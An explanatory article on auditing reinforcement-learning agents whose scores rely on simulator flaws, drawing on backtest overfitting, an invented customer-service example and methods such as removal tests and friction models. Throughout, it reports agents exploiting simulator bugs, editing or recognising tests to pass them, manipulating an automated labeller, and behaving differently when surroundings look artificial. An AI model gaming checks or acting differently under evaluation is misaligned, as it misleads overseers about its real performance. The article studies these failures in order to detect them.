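# Detecting Reward That an Agent Earns Only Because Its Simulator Is Wrong

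## Why agents earn reward that only the simulator pays

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone well. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its learned rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal version. The surroundings have a state. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function turns a state and an action into a number. The policy maps everything the agent has observed so far to probabilities over its next action. When the agent is a language model, its actions are mostly text, including calls to tools such as a booking system.

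Much of this trial and error takes place in a simulator, which is anything that stands in for the real setting while an agent trains or is scored. Real interaction costs money, can hurt people or expose their data, and can't be rerun exactly. *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator by its lack of consequences. The software records transitions and rewards, but nothing happens in the world. Its owner can therefore run many copies at once, return the agent to any chosen state, or sample several outcomes of the same action. None of this is possible in deployment, the real setting where the agent has to work.

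Robots train in physics engines, programs that compute motion and contact from equations. Modern engines can run thousands of simulated robots at once, but they simplify the physics. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that most engines treat bodies as perfectly rigid, approximate contact crudely, and leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load. Other agents train inside a learned world model, a neural network trained on recorded experience to predict what happens next. Language models can do the same job in text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that predict the next web page, a terminal's output, a tool's response or a user's reply.

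Many simulators combine several kinds of parts, any of which can differ from its real counterpart. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, ordinary code runs the airline's or shop's database, and a fixed rule checks the database at the end. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) sorts the differences by whether they lie in what the agent observes, which actions it has, how the world responds, or how the reward is produced.

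### A backtest is a simulator of a market

Quantitative traders, who choose trades by formula, face the same problem in backtests. *A Typical Backtest* defines a backtest as a historical simulation of a strategy over some past period. The strategy is the policy, recorded prices serve as the transition function, and profit is the reward. *The probability of backtest overfitting*, by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, notes that investment firms use backtests to select strategies and allocate capital.

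Traders learned to distrust backtests because strategies that looked good on paper kept disappointing in practice. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) attributes much of this to repeated trials. A researcher tests many variations of a strategy on the same stretch of history and keeps the best one, which then fits the quirks of that stretch and often does poorly on new data. The more variations someone tries, the more likely the winner is to be overfit. Analysts rarely report how many they tried, so an investor who sees only the winner can't tell whether its results reflect a real pattern or luck. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, also by Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, finds that under memory effects, where past prices influence later ones, an overfit strategy has a negative expected return on new data rather than zero.

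Paper profit is also suspect, regardless of the number of tries, because recorded prices do not move when a simulated strategy buys. A strategy can profit from trades that no real market would have filled at that price, and it will earn the same false profit on any other stretch of recorded history. Testing on fresh data therefore corrects for luck but not for this error. Someone auditing a trained agent likewise has to distinguish luck from simulator error.

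### Four causes of an inflated score

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company trains a customer-service agent in a simulator where a language model plays the customers and code runs the order database. For comparison, it keeps a reference policy, which is the agent as it was before this training. On 1,000 simulated tasks that the company did not use for training or for choosing among versions, the trained agent completes 84% and the reference policy 60%. The company has not tried either with real customers, and wants to know how much of the 24-point improvement will carry over to them.

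The simulator may simply be easy for any agent. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people playing the customer, then with 31 language models in that role. They used the same agent throughout and did not train it. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteer their details early, stay polite and rarely push back. Only 1.0% of the turns written by GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, were short, against 29.0% of the human turns. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on the same benchmark, with 63.6% success with people against 82.4–84.4% with three frontier models as customers. The human figure is the same in both studies, though the agent was GPT-5.2 in the first and GPT-5.5 in the second. If the second study reused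 the first study's human figure, part of its wider gap comes from a better agent rather than easier customers. A simulator can also understate an agent's success. With two small pretrained models as customers, the agent in *MIMESIS* scored 15 to 16 points below the human figure.

The trained agent may instead have found a flaw in the simulator that it can exploit for reward. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that robot policies can score very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. Navigation robots, for instance, have learned to slide along simulated walls. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. Simulated users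 can be exploited too. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) points out that they tend to agree with an agent's mistakes, and an agent can learn during training to earn reward from that agreement.

Luck is a third explanation. If the company had trained forty versions and reported the best score on the tasks it used to choose among them, that score would overstate the chosen version's success rate. In the example, the tasks are fresh, and the standard error of an 84% success rate over 1,000 tasks is only about 1.2 percentage points, so luck in the choice of tasks can explain little of a 24-point gain. But an exploited flaw would raise the score as much on fresh tasks from the same simulator as on the old ones.

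Finally, the scoring rule may be as wrong in deployment as it is in the simulator. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense. Pan and colleagues also give an example of this from a simulation of cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller policies merged the car they controlled, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down, which raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. A real highway would have behaved in much the same way, so a more faithful traffic model would not have helped. τ-bench's rule has a similar weakness, and it errs in both directions. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the human customers judged 33% of the runs it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the runs it marked as failures to be successes.

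The subject here is only the exploited flaw, which a useful check has to distinguish from the other three. The literature's terms don't help much, since some authors call all of this reward hacking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) draws the sharpest distinction between reward hacking and model exploitation. It defines reward hacking as two reward functions ranking a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same world, and model exploitation as two transition models, such as a simulator's and reality's, ranking the pair in opposite orders under the same reward function. The paper also proves that one can recast any case of model exploitation as reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function, but not the reverse. That may be part of why people confuse the terms.

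### Measuring the simulator-only gain

The obvious measurement is to run the trained agent in both places and subtract. Aljalbout and colleagues call the absolute value of this difference the performance gap. For the present purpose it isn't enough, because it mixes what the agent learned to exploit with whatever makes the simulator easy or hard for everyone. Removing that common part takes the reference policy as well. Write sim(·) for a policy's score in the simulator and real(·) for its score in deployment. The simulator-only gain is then

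D = [sim(trained) − sim(reference)] − [real(trained) − real(reference)]

It is the trained policy's improvement over the reference policy in the simulator, minus its improvement in deployment. Equivalently, it is the trained policy's gap (simulator reward minus deployment reward) minus the reference policy's gap.

Suppose the invented company's agent completes 64% of real tasks, 20 points fewer than in the simulator. If the reference policy completes 40% of real tasks, the gain in deployment is 24 points, the same as in the simulator, and D is zero because the simulator was 20 points too easy for both. If the reference policy completes 58%, the gain in deployment is only 6 points and D is 18, although the agent's performance gap is still 20 points. The gap can even be zero when D is large. If simulated customers are harsher than real ones, the reference policy might complete 75% of tasks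 with real customers, up from 60% in the simulator, while the trained agent completes 84% in both. The agent's performance gap is then zero, but 15 of its 24 points of improvement exist only in the simulator.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant against a language model instructed to play a user, and the assistant's reward in the simulator rose. In a study with 283 people, the trained assistant won 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with the untrained version, where 50% means no difference. The simulated reward and the human win rate are on different scales, so they don't give a single value of D, but the direction of the difference is clear.

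D is a good but imperfect measure, because subtraction fully removes the effect of an easy simulator only when the simulator adds the same number of points to every policy's success rate. If a simulator instead multiplies every success rate by 1.2, real rates of 70% and 50% become 84% and 60%, and D is 4 points although neither policy exploited anything. If it halves every policy's failure rate, simulated rates of 84% and 60% correspond to real rates of 68% and 20%, and D is −24 points, which could hide a good deal of exploitation. A small D, whether positive or negative, should not by itself decide whether a policy exploited the simulator.

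The other causes affect D differently. Selecting an agent for a lucky score inflates sim(trained) and therefore D, so the scores in the formula should come from fresh tasks. A wrong scoring rule tends to cancel out if the same rule is used in both simulation and deployment, so D can be near zero for an agent that customers dislike. If a database check scores the agent in simulation and people score it in deployment, D also includes the disagreement between the two rules. If the reference policy is an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, it may already exploit the simulator's flaw, in which case D measures only the exploitation that came later.

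### Why stronger optimisation finds more flaws

People can use a simulator for years without noticing a flaw that a training run exposes in an afternoon. This happens partly because training selects for errors that raise the reward. A simulator's errors make the reward too high in some situations and too low in others, and a policy that has never trained in the simulator encounters both kinds more or less by chance. Training reinforces whatever raised the simulated reward, so the policy shifts towards situations where the reward is too high and away from those where it is too low. A trader who keeps the best of many backtests selects strategies in the same way. Roboticists call the resulting inflation simulation optimisation bias. Even if a flaw would come up by chance in only one conversation in ten thousand, it needs to raise the reward only a few times before the policy starts to trigger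 it regularly, and parallel copies and resets make ten thousand conversations easy to run.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an older Interconnects blog post, describes simulator exploitation as a counterpart of over-optimisation. In its account, the optimiser turns strange features of the designer's tool into powerful behaviour.

Good average accuracy does not prevent this. Engineers usually fit a learned simulator by minimising its one-step prediction error, but *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the result is never a perfect copy, however much data or however large a model they use. The paper proposes using an adversary to search for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, then correcting the simulator for that policy.

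*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that a simulator and reality always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders if they do not rank all policies identically, each has some policies that do better than others, and the agent can adjust its action probabilities at least slightly in every direction. The core of the proof compares the slopes of the simulated and real values. Unless the two values rise in the same direction wherever both have a slope, some small change to some policy raises one and lowers the other, and the policies before and after that change are the pair. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not rule out such reversals. In terms of D, a reversal means that the simulator-only gain exceeds the whole simulated gain (more than 24 points in the company's case), so training has made the agent worse.

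The theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions. It shows that a bad pair exists, but not that a training run will find it or that the damage will be large. A separate bound limits the size of a reversal. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities (in total variation distance), let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let H be the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Then a reversal cannot exceed about H²δ both in the simulator and in reality. If δ is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 out of a maximum total reward of 10 at a horizon of 10 steps, and 10 out of 100 at a horizon of 100 steps. A horizon ten times longer therefore raises the bound from 1% of the attainable reward to 10%, even though the simulator is just as accurate. Actual reversals may be much smaller.

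Experiments show the effect of optimisation strength more directly, though less generally. Pan and colleagues trained policies of very different sizes on nine deliberately faulty reward functions. The true reward fell in five of the nine, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some model size, as in the highway case, so someone testing only the smaller models would have had little warning. These faults were in the reward functions, but there is no obvious reason why agents should find flaws in the simulated world less easily.

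The most telling experiment on simulated users is in *LOGIGEN* (2026), a system that generates practice tasks for tool-using agents. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, with the same language model playing the user, once at a low temperature and once at a higher one, which makes replies more varied. Reward rose faster and ended higher with the more predictable, low-temperature user. The agent trained with that user kept scoring well with it through the end of training. But when a different language model played the user, the agent's score on retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then dropped sharply, a problem that was not visible in the training curve over those last few hundred steps. The agent trained at the higher temperature held steady or improved on the same test and eventually overtook it. Neither test involved human customers, so the drop shows that the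 low-temperature agent had adapted to one particular simulator, but not how it would have performed with people.

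## Tracing a high score to the simulator feature behind it

The invented company can't calculate D yet because it has no results from real customers, but it can look for the source of its 24-point gain using the simulator alone. An auditor lists what the simulator gets wrong, checks for scores that no policy could reach without exploiting those errors, and finds the episodes that contribute most to the gain. The auditor then removes the suspected feature and scores both policies again.

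### What the simulator gets wrong

The auditor should write the list of flaws before watching the trained agent, because a list written afterwards will tend to include only flaws that produce odd-looking behaviour. The four headings in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* are a good start: observation, action, transition and reward. The paper's examples for language-model agents are mostly mundane. Real users mistype, add irrelevant text, or speak through transcription software that makes errors. Real systems have overlapping tools, while a simulator has a few distinct ones, and calls can time out or return half a response. A simulator's reward often counts only correct answers and leaves out the time and money spent on them.

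Some of these gaps are large. In tests the paper cites, users wrote in Chinese instead of English. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the tool's fields in Chinese, which the software could not accept. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. A simulator whose customers all write in English would not expose these errors. This gap would be of the "easy for everyone" kind, though, unless training had made the agent more dependent on English.

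An audit therefore needs one more column, for the behaviour that each flaw could reward. The company's list might begin like this:

| Heading | In the simulator | With real customers | Behaviour the flaw could reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Customers give the right order number at once | Many forget or mistype it | Acting without checking the order |
| Action | Six tools with distinct names | Forty tools, some nearly identical | Choosing a tool by its name alone |
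| Transition | Refund calls always succeed | Some calls fail without warning | Confirming a refund without checking it |
| Transition | Customers agree to most proposals | Customers argue or leave | Guessing, then asking the customer to agree |
| Reward | Only the final database counts | Customers also mind waiting | Making twenty lookups where two would do |

Anything possible only in a simulator also belongs on the list. Besides parallel copies, resets and repeated sampling of one action's outcome, Vandergrift and colleagues point to tuning a training run's settings. A researcher can try twenty settings in a simulator and discard nineteen of the runs, but in deployment the damage from nineteen bad runs would remain.

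A policy trained with these powers can still work well without them. Vandergrift and colleagues trained an agent on MountainCar, a small control task, and moved it to random states during the first two million steps. It learned a better policy than an agent trained without resets, and it kept that advantage after the resets stopped. The powers are a problem when the score depends on them. If the company's scoring script restarts conversations that went badly, or keeps the best of several replies from the same customer, the 84% includes help that the agent won't have in deployment. The list should record whether each power was available during scoring or only during training.

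Traders have a list of their own. Quantopian's *9 Mistakes Quants Make That Cause Backtests to Lie* comes from a 2015 talk by Tucker Balch, a computing professor who also worked at an investment research firm. Three of his mistakes carry over directly:

- *Look-ahead* means using information before it would have been available, such as deciding on a trade from the day's closing price and then assuming a purchase at that same price. Balch found that even a slight look-ahead can produce fantastic, false returns. An agent has the same advantage if it can read a file or an internal variable that the real system will not expose.
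- *Survivorship* means testing only on what lasted. A backtest on today's members of a stock index leaves out the companies that failed along the way, and Balch's firm found that this adds 3–5% a year to performance. A simulated customer built from completed support chats likewise leaves out everyone who gave up.
- *Assumed fills* are trades that the backtest grants and a market would not, such as buying $10 million of a $1 million company. The agent's version is a tool call that always works. Adding such missing costs and failures back is a check in its own right, which the next section describes.

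A simulator's flaws can also be planted deliberately, as Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*.

### Scores that no honest policy could reach

No list of exploits will be complete, so the auditor works out the highest score a policy could get by doing the task as intended and investigates any score above it. This can reveal exploits that nobody thought of.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses the simplest ceiling on an honest score, zero, by altering the tests in programming tasks so that no correct solution can pass. One version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Any pass means that the model cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognises them. GPT-5 passed 54.0% of the tasks in one set, although the prompts discouraged cheating.

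Even a ceiling of zero needs checking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused these tasks and found that the alteration had broken some test files, which no longer compiled or lacked something they needed. It dropped 54 of 348 tasks in one set and 66 of 348 in another. Ordinary cheating would probably fail on a broken test file too, so keeping those tasks would have made the models look more honest than they were.

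The company could build a similar set of, say, 100 tasks that require an order number the customer does not know and no tool can find. An honest agent should complete almost none of them. If the trained agent completes 15, the order numbers are leaking from somewhere, or the simulated customer is supplying them when it shouldn't.

Physical limits can also set a ceiling. In several recent cases, language-model agents write kernels, small programs that carry out one calculation on a graphics processor, and are scored on how fast the kernels run. Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, calculated the shortest possible running time from the arithmetic and memory traffic a task needs and the specifications of the chip. If a task has to move 3 gigabytes through memory that carries 3 terabytes a second, no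 kernel can finish it in under a millisecond, and a kernel that appears to do so has skipped some of the work. They also gave this analysis to a language model that reviewed the code, so that it had a description of the work the kernel should do. Without their integrity checks, the reported speedups would have been up to 1.9 times too high.

Sometimes the calculation is unnecessary. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speedups of more than 1,000 times, caused by a test harness that reused its inputs.

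Most exploits don't push a score past a known limit. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which also scores kernels against hardware limits, rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5%, but it relied on runtime checks and automated code review to find them. The most common trick was to compute at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back, which can make a kernel faster without making it impossibly fast. Similarly, the company learns nothing from 84% being below 100%. A ceiling is much more useful on a subset of tasks where honest success should be rare.

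A score above the ceiling may also mean that the ceiling is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) describes a program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote in 2014 to search for quantum-optics experiments in a simulator. He gave it two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found a state with ten. The simulator was right. The program had arranged the light paths so that nothing fixed which crystal the photons came from, which added a possibility Krenn had not counted. He needed several days of discussion with his supervisor to work this out.

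### Finding the episodes behind the gain

An average over 1,000 tasks says little about where a gain comes from. Suppose the company's tasks divide as follows:

| Task type | Tasks | Completed by reference policy | Completed by trained policy | Points of overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order enquiries | 400 | 320 | 352 | 3.2 |
| Exchanges | 300 | 180 | 222 | 4.2 |
| Refunds | 300 | 100 | 266 | 16.6 |
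| All | 1,000 | 600 | 840 | 24.0 |

Refunds make up 30% of the tasks but account for more than two-thirds of the gain. They may simply have had the most room for improvement, so this does not show that anything is wrong. But it is a reason for the auditor to start with refund conversations in which the trained agent succeeds and the reference policy fails on the same task.

The next step is to find where in those conversations the two policies diverge. In a simulator, the auditor can return to a chosen turn, change one reply and let the conversation continue. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not Every User Says It All*, using 150 partial dialogues in which the agent had missed part of what a simulated customer said. They restored the lost reply in some continuations and made the agent ask for it in others, to see which changes allowed the agent to complete the task. Suppose the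 decisive turn in the company's refund conversations is usually one where the trained agent proposes an amount without looking up the order, and the customer agrees.

People have found most real exploits this way, by watching what the agent was doing. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, most of them directly from the researchers involved. In one, agents each controlled a unit in StarCraft II battles, and their rewards rose as the team had hoped, with no sign of an exploit in the reward curve. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

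In another case, the agent's high score pointed to the problem. The agent was playing the dungeon game NetHack and had to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It was credited with success in 40% of games, while earlier methods had often failed completely. The recorded games showed that it stayed on the first level and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the reward function recorded a success.

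A missing consequence can be equally good evidence that a reward came from a simulator error. OpenAI's Minecraft agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, and the reward function rewarded it. But the agent couldn't use such items, so it never made a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools. In the company's case, a refund that really went through should leave a payment record as well as a changed order.

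Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent discovered movements that stopped the monsters from firing and could extinguish fireballs as they formed. The researchers noted that the agent had access to the network's hidden state, which amounts to reading the game engine's memory rather than the screen. This is close to what traders call look-ahead, and an auditor could have put it on the list before training began.

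These accounts don't show how often reading episodes works, because each is a case where somebody noticed the problem. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. After correcting its kernel benchmark with a fairer speed baseline and hidden tests, it had two language models read the 453 winning kernels that still seemed faster than the baseline, and confirmed six more hacks that the corrections had missed. Automatic reading can thus cover far more episodes than people could.

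Automatic readers can be exploited too. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first began adding comments that attributed impressive skills to trivial code, and the second copied those descriptions into its labels. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments. For the same reason, a model that reviews the company's refund conversations should see the tool calls and database changes, and shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what it did.

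### Removing the feature and scoring again

The company now suspects that the simulated customer agrees too readily and that the trained agent has learned to guess. It changes the customer so that it accepts only proposals that match its actual order. It leaves everything else alone and doesn't retrain either policy. On the same 1,000 tasks, the trained policy's success rate falls from 84% to 74% and the reference policy's from 60% to 58%.

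Write sim*(·) for a score in the changed simulator. The part of the gain that depended on the feature is

F = [sim(trained) − sim(reference)] − [sim*(trained) − sim*(reference)]

or (84 − 60) − (74 − 58) = 8 points. The trained policy lost 10 points, but the reference policy lost 2 of them as well, so those 2 reflect a harder simulator rather than anything the agent learned in training. The remaining 16 points of gain do not depend on this feature, although they may depend on others.

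F is also less precise than the scores it is computed from. With 1,000 tasks and four independent success rates, its standard error is about 2.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 14 points. Using the same tasks for all four scores usually narrows the interval, because differences in task difficulty then partly cancel out.

Bao and colleagues' results show why the reference policy matters. They trained agents with a simulated customer who states everything clearly, then tested them with one whose sentences each had a 40% chance of being replaced by a note that the sentence was inaudible. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a trained 4-billion-parameter model fell from 53.9% to 41.2%, while the untrained model fell further, from 46.7% to 32.0%. The gain from training therefore rose from 7.2 points to 9.2, although the trained model's drop alone would have suggested that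 it depended heavily on an ideal customer. On a set of booking tasks called ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter model's gain went from 25.9 points to 23.0. Three runs of one configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, so neither change in the gain means much. Clear speech made the tasks easier for trained and untrained models alike, and there is little sign that training had exploited it.

They removed the feature by deleting sentences from the simulated customer's messages before the agent saw them, and left the customer itself unchanged. This method is worth copying because telling the customer to be vaguer could also have changed its goal or behavior, which would have made the cause of any drop in score unclear. For a navigation robot, the equivalent would be to switch off sliding along walls and leave the rest of the physics untouched.

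Balch's talk describes a removal test that eliminated the whole gain. A strategy he had helped develop had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) above 7 in the backtest but made almost nothing in live trading. His team suspected the predictive model and ran a backtest over the weeks of live trading. That backtest was also flat, presumably because the recorded prices now included the effect of their own trades. After they stopped trading, the simulated profits came back. When they made the simulator's prices move against each trade, the original backtest was flat too.

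A removal test can mislead because the change may be unfamiliar to the trained agent as well as less exploitable. If an agent has only dealt with agreeable customers, any unusual reply might lower its score, even if it had never guessed an amount. One control is to make an equally unfamiliar change that leaves the suspected feature in place, such as having customers chat about the weather, and see whether the score drops as much.

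Removing one flaw may not change the score if another flaw rewards the same behaviour. For example, the agent might be able to learn the right refund amount from either an agreeable customer or an error message that reveals it. When several entries on the list would reward the same behaviour, the auditor should remove them together as well as one at a time. A small F rules out only the feature that the auditor removed, and a flaw that is not on the list still inflates both the old score and the new one.

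### Cues that reveal a simulation

An agent might also behave differently when its surroundings look artificial than when they look real. Its simulated score would then overstate its real performance even if the simulated customers, tools and rewards were otherwise accurate.

The clearest example among Dharna and colleagues' accounts comes from research on the evolution of self-copying computer programs. The researchers wanted to keep the programs from copying themselves faster, so they tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates still rose because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying during the test.

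The evidence for language models is weaker. In a test of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's researchers hid a sentence about pizza toppings in a pile of documents on programming and start-ups. The model found the sentence and added that it was so out of place that somebody might have inserted it as a test. The model could recognise the test, but it answered the question as asked, and Dharna and colleagues note that such a remark does not by itself show exploitation. Auriel's post *Your Data Screams "This Is a Simulation" and the Model Acts Accordingly* claims that models cheat more or put in less effort once they notice templated data or nonsense email addresses. The post is a practitioner's opinion and gives no measurements, but it is a useful source of cues to check.

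The company can test for this by swapping the cues. It makes two copies of each task with the same request, tools, correct outcome and customer behaviour. One copy has placeholder email addresses, round prices and consecutive order numbers, while the other has details that look like those in its real records. It then runs both policies on both copies and calculates F as before. It should compare behaviour as well as scores. Suppose the trained agent verifies the customer's identity in 95% of the artificial-looking conversations and 70% of the realistic ones. If the database check ignores identity, the success rate won't reflect this important difference. Putting artificial-looking details into recorded real tasks also helps to confirm that the cues are responsible.

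A difference between the copies is good evidence, as long as only the cues changed. The absence of a difference is harder to interpret. Being in a simulation may not affect the agent's behaviour, or the agent may have recognised both copies as artificial from something the company overlooked, such as the customer's writing style.

### A reason stated in advance

All of these checks start from a finished policy. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, instead ask researchers to state, before testing a strategy, why it should make money.

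Arnott and colleagues give the example of a strategy for shares on the New York Stock Exchange, which they found by searching thousands of letter combinations. It buys companies whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U there. The strategy did well from 1963 to 1988, the period on which they developed it, and even better from 1989 to 2015. It earned nearly 6% a year that the usual market factors do not explain, gained almost 50% during the financial crisis, and traded so rarely that costs would hardly matter.

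Here a test on later data failed to expose a worthless strategy, and accounting for realistic trading costs would have failed too. The strategy is suspect because there is no reason it should work. Arnott and colleagues don't accept explanations made up after seeing the result, because people would probably have made up the opposite explanation for the opposite result.

The ticker strategy is an example of luck rather than a faulty simulator, but the demand is useful for agents too. Before opening any transcripts, the company could write down that it expects the trained agent to complete more refunds because it will look up the order before proposing an amount. If that explanation is right, lookups in refund conversations should increase, and the gain should remain when customers stop agreeing to everything. If lookups have not increased, the gain has another cause.

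Insisting on a reason before accepting a policy can rule out good ones, since much of the point of trial-and-error learning is to find strategies nobody thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that was so unconventional that some onlookers suspected the operator of a mistake. The move helped win the game, and Go players have since absorbed the idea, but anyone who required a reason in advance would have rejected it. Arnott and colleagues recognise this danger, pointing out that one can avoid every false strategy by rejecting all strategies, and that the hard part is not to lose too many good ones.

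The more a simulator can differ from reality, the more suspicion a surprising behaviour deserves. The rules of Go are the same in a program as on a board, so AlphaGo had little to exploit apart from its opponent. A simulated customer, however, may not behave like a real one. Surprising behaviour can also be unacceptable even when it works in reality. When researchers used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, the controller kept it stable with magnetic coils intended for another purpose. The physicists were impressed, but asked the team not to do it again because it put a dangerous strain on the machine. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still succeeded.

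Surprising results should therefore lead to more testing rather than automatic rejection, and an explanation found afterwards can still count if it predicts something new. Krenn understood his ten-dimensional state only after the program had found it, but the explanation let his group design further experiments by hand and predict effects, some of which other laboratories have since observed. Arnott and colleagues are stricter, partly because finance has so little fresh data. They note that medical researchers can explore first and run a trial afterwards. The company can generate as many fresh tasks as it likes, but they all come from the suspect simulator, so it should test any explanation found after the result with the suspected feature removed, or with real customers.

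## Adding the costs, delays and failures the simulator leaves out

A removal test takes out something false, but many simulators are wrong because of what they leave out. In them, every tool call works, every answer comes back at once, and trading is free. An auditor can add realistic failures, delays and costs, then measure how much of the trained policy's gain remains. Traders do this with slippage models, which estimate the difference between the price a backtest assumes and the price a real trade would get.

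### What a real trade costs

Suppose a strategy triggers a purchase of 40,000 shares when the last recorded price is $50. A naive backtest prices the whole purchase at $50. A slippage model adds three costs.

- *Bid-ask spread.* Sellers always ask a little more than buyers offer. If the best bid is $49.98 and the best ask $50.02, a buyer who wants the shares now pays 2 cents above the midpoint, or $800 on the whole order.
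- *Delay.* The order takes time to arrive, and other traders may be acting on the same information. If the price has typically risen 3 cents by then, the delay costs $1,200.
- *Market impact.* The order itself pushes the price up, because it uses up the cheapest shares on offer and other traders notice it.

Traders often estimate impact with a square-root formula:

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

The formula I = Yσ√(Q/V) estimates I, the fraction by which the price has moved by the time the order is complete. σ is the stock's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), Q is the size of the order and V is the number of shares traded in a day. Y is a constant, usually near 1, that traders fit to their own records. Suppose the order is for 40,000 shares of a $50 stock with a volatility of 2% and a daily volume of 1 million shares. If Y is 1, the price moves by 0.02 × √0.04 = 0.4%, or 20 cents.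 The early shares cost less than the late ones. If the price climbs along the same square-root curve while the order fills, the average extra cost per share is two-thirds of the final move, about 13.3 cents, which adds up to $5,333 for the order.

The three costs come to about $7,300. If selling the shares later costs as much again, a strategy that correctly predicts a 0.5% rise shows a $10,000 profit in the naive backtest but loses about $4,700 in the market. The same prediction would still be profitable on an order below roughly 12,700 shares, because an order four times larger has twice the impact per share and so eight times the total impact. The formula is an empirical regularity, and firms refit it as they trade.

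A slippage model deducts a charge from the profit, but the recorded prices still don't react to the trade. A real purchase might have changed the next hour's prices, other traders' decisions and the strategy's own next signal. Replayed conversations have the same defect, because the recorded customer responds to what the human agent wrote, regardless of what the new agent writes.

### Strategies that can't pay their costs

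*A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs* (Novy-Marx and Velikov, 2015) calculates how trading costs affect 23 well-known strategies, using US share prices from 1963 onwards (1973 for some). Each strategy buys one group of shares and bets against another. Turnover, the share of the portfolio that the strategy replaces each month, matters most. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, shows how much replacing the whole portfolio once would have to cost to wipe out the strategy's average profit.

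| Strategy | Monthly turnover | Monthly return before costs | Monthly cost | Monthly return after costs | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (cheap relative to book value) | 2.9% | 0.47% | 0.05% | 0.42% | 16% |
| Momentum (last year's winners) | 34.5% | 1.33% | 0.65% | 0.68% | 3.9% |
| Industry-relative reversals (last month's laggards) | 90.3% | 0.98% | 1.78% | −0.80% | 1.1% |
| High-frequency combination | 91.0% | 1.61% | 1.45% | 0.16% | 1.8% |

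The actual cost of replacing these portfolios was between about 1.6% and 2%. The value strategy would have stayed profitable at costs many times higher, while the high-frequency combination barely broke even. That combination had the highest return of all 23 strategies before costs, but after costs it earned less than half as much as value, and four of the six high-turnover strategies lost money. Leaving out costs therefore inflates every score a little and also favours whichever strategy trades most, so someone who picks the best backtest will tend to pick that one.

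These costs include only the spread, so they apply to a small trader whose orders don't move prices. When Novy-Marx and Velikov include price impact, they estimate that momentum's profit would disappear once about $5 billion of new money was invested on each of the long and short sides. Spreads fell sharply after 2000, so the same strategies would now be cheaper to trade than these long-run averages suggest.

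### Break-even friction for an agent

An agent's equivalent of turnover is the number of steps that could go wrong. To test for this, the auditor freezes the trained policy and the reference policy, so that neither learns anything more, and runs both on the same tasks with increasing friction. The auditor then plots the trained policy's gain over the reference policy against the amount of friction. The gain reaches zero at the break-even level, which the auditor can compare with the friction in deployment.

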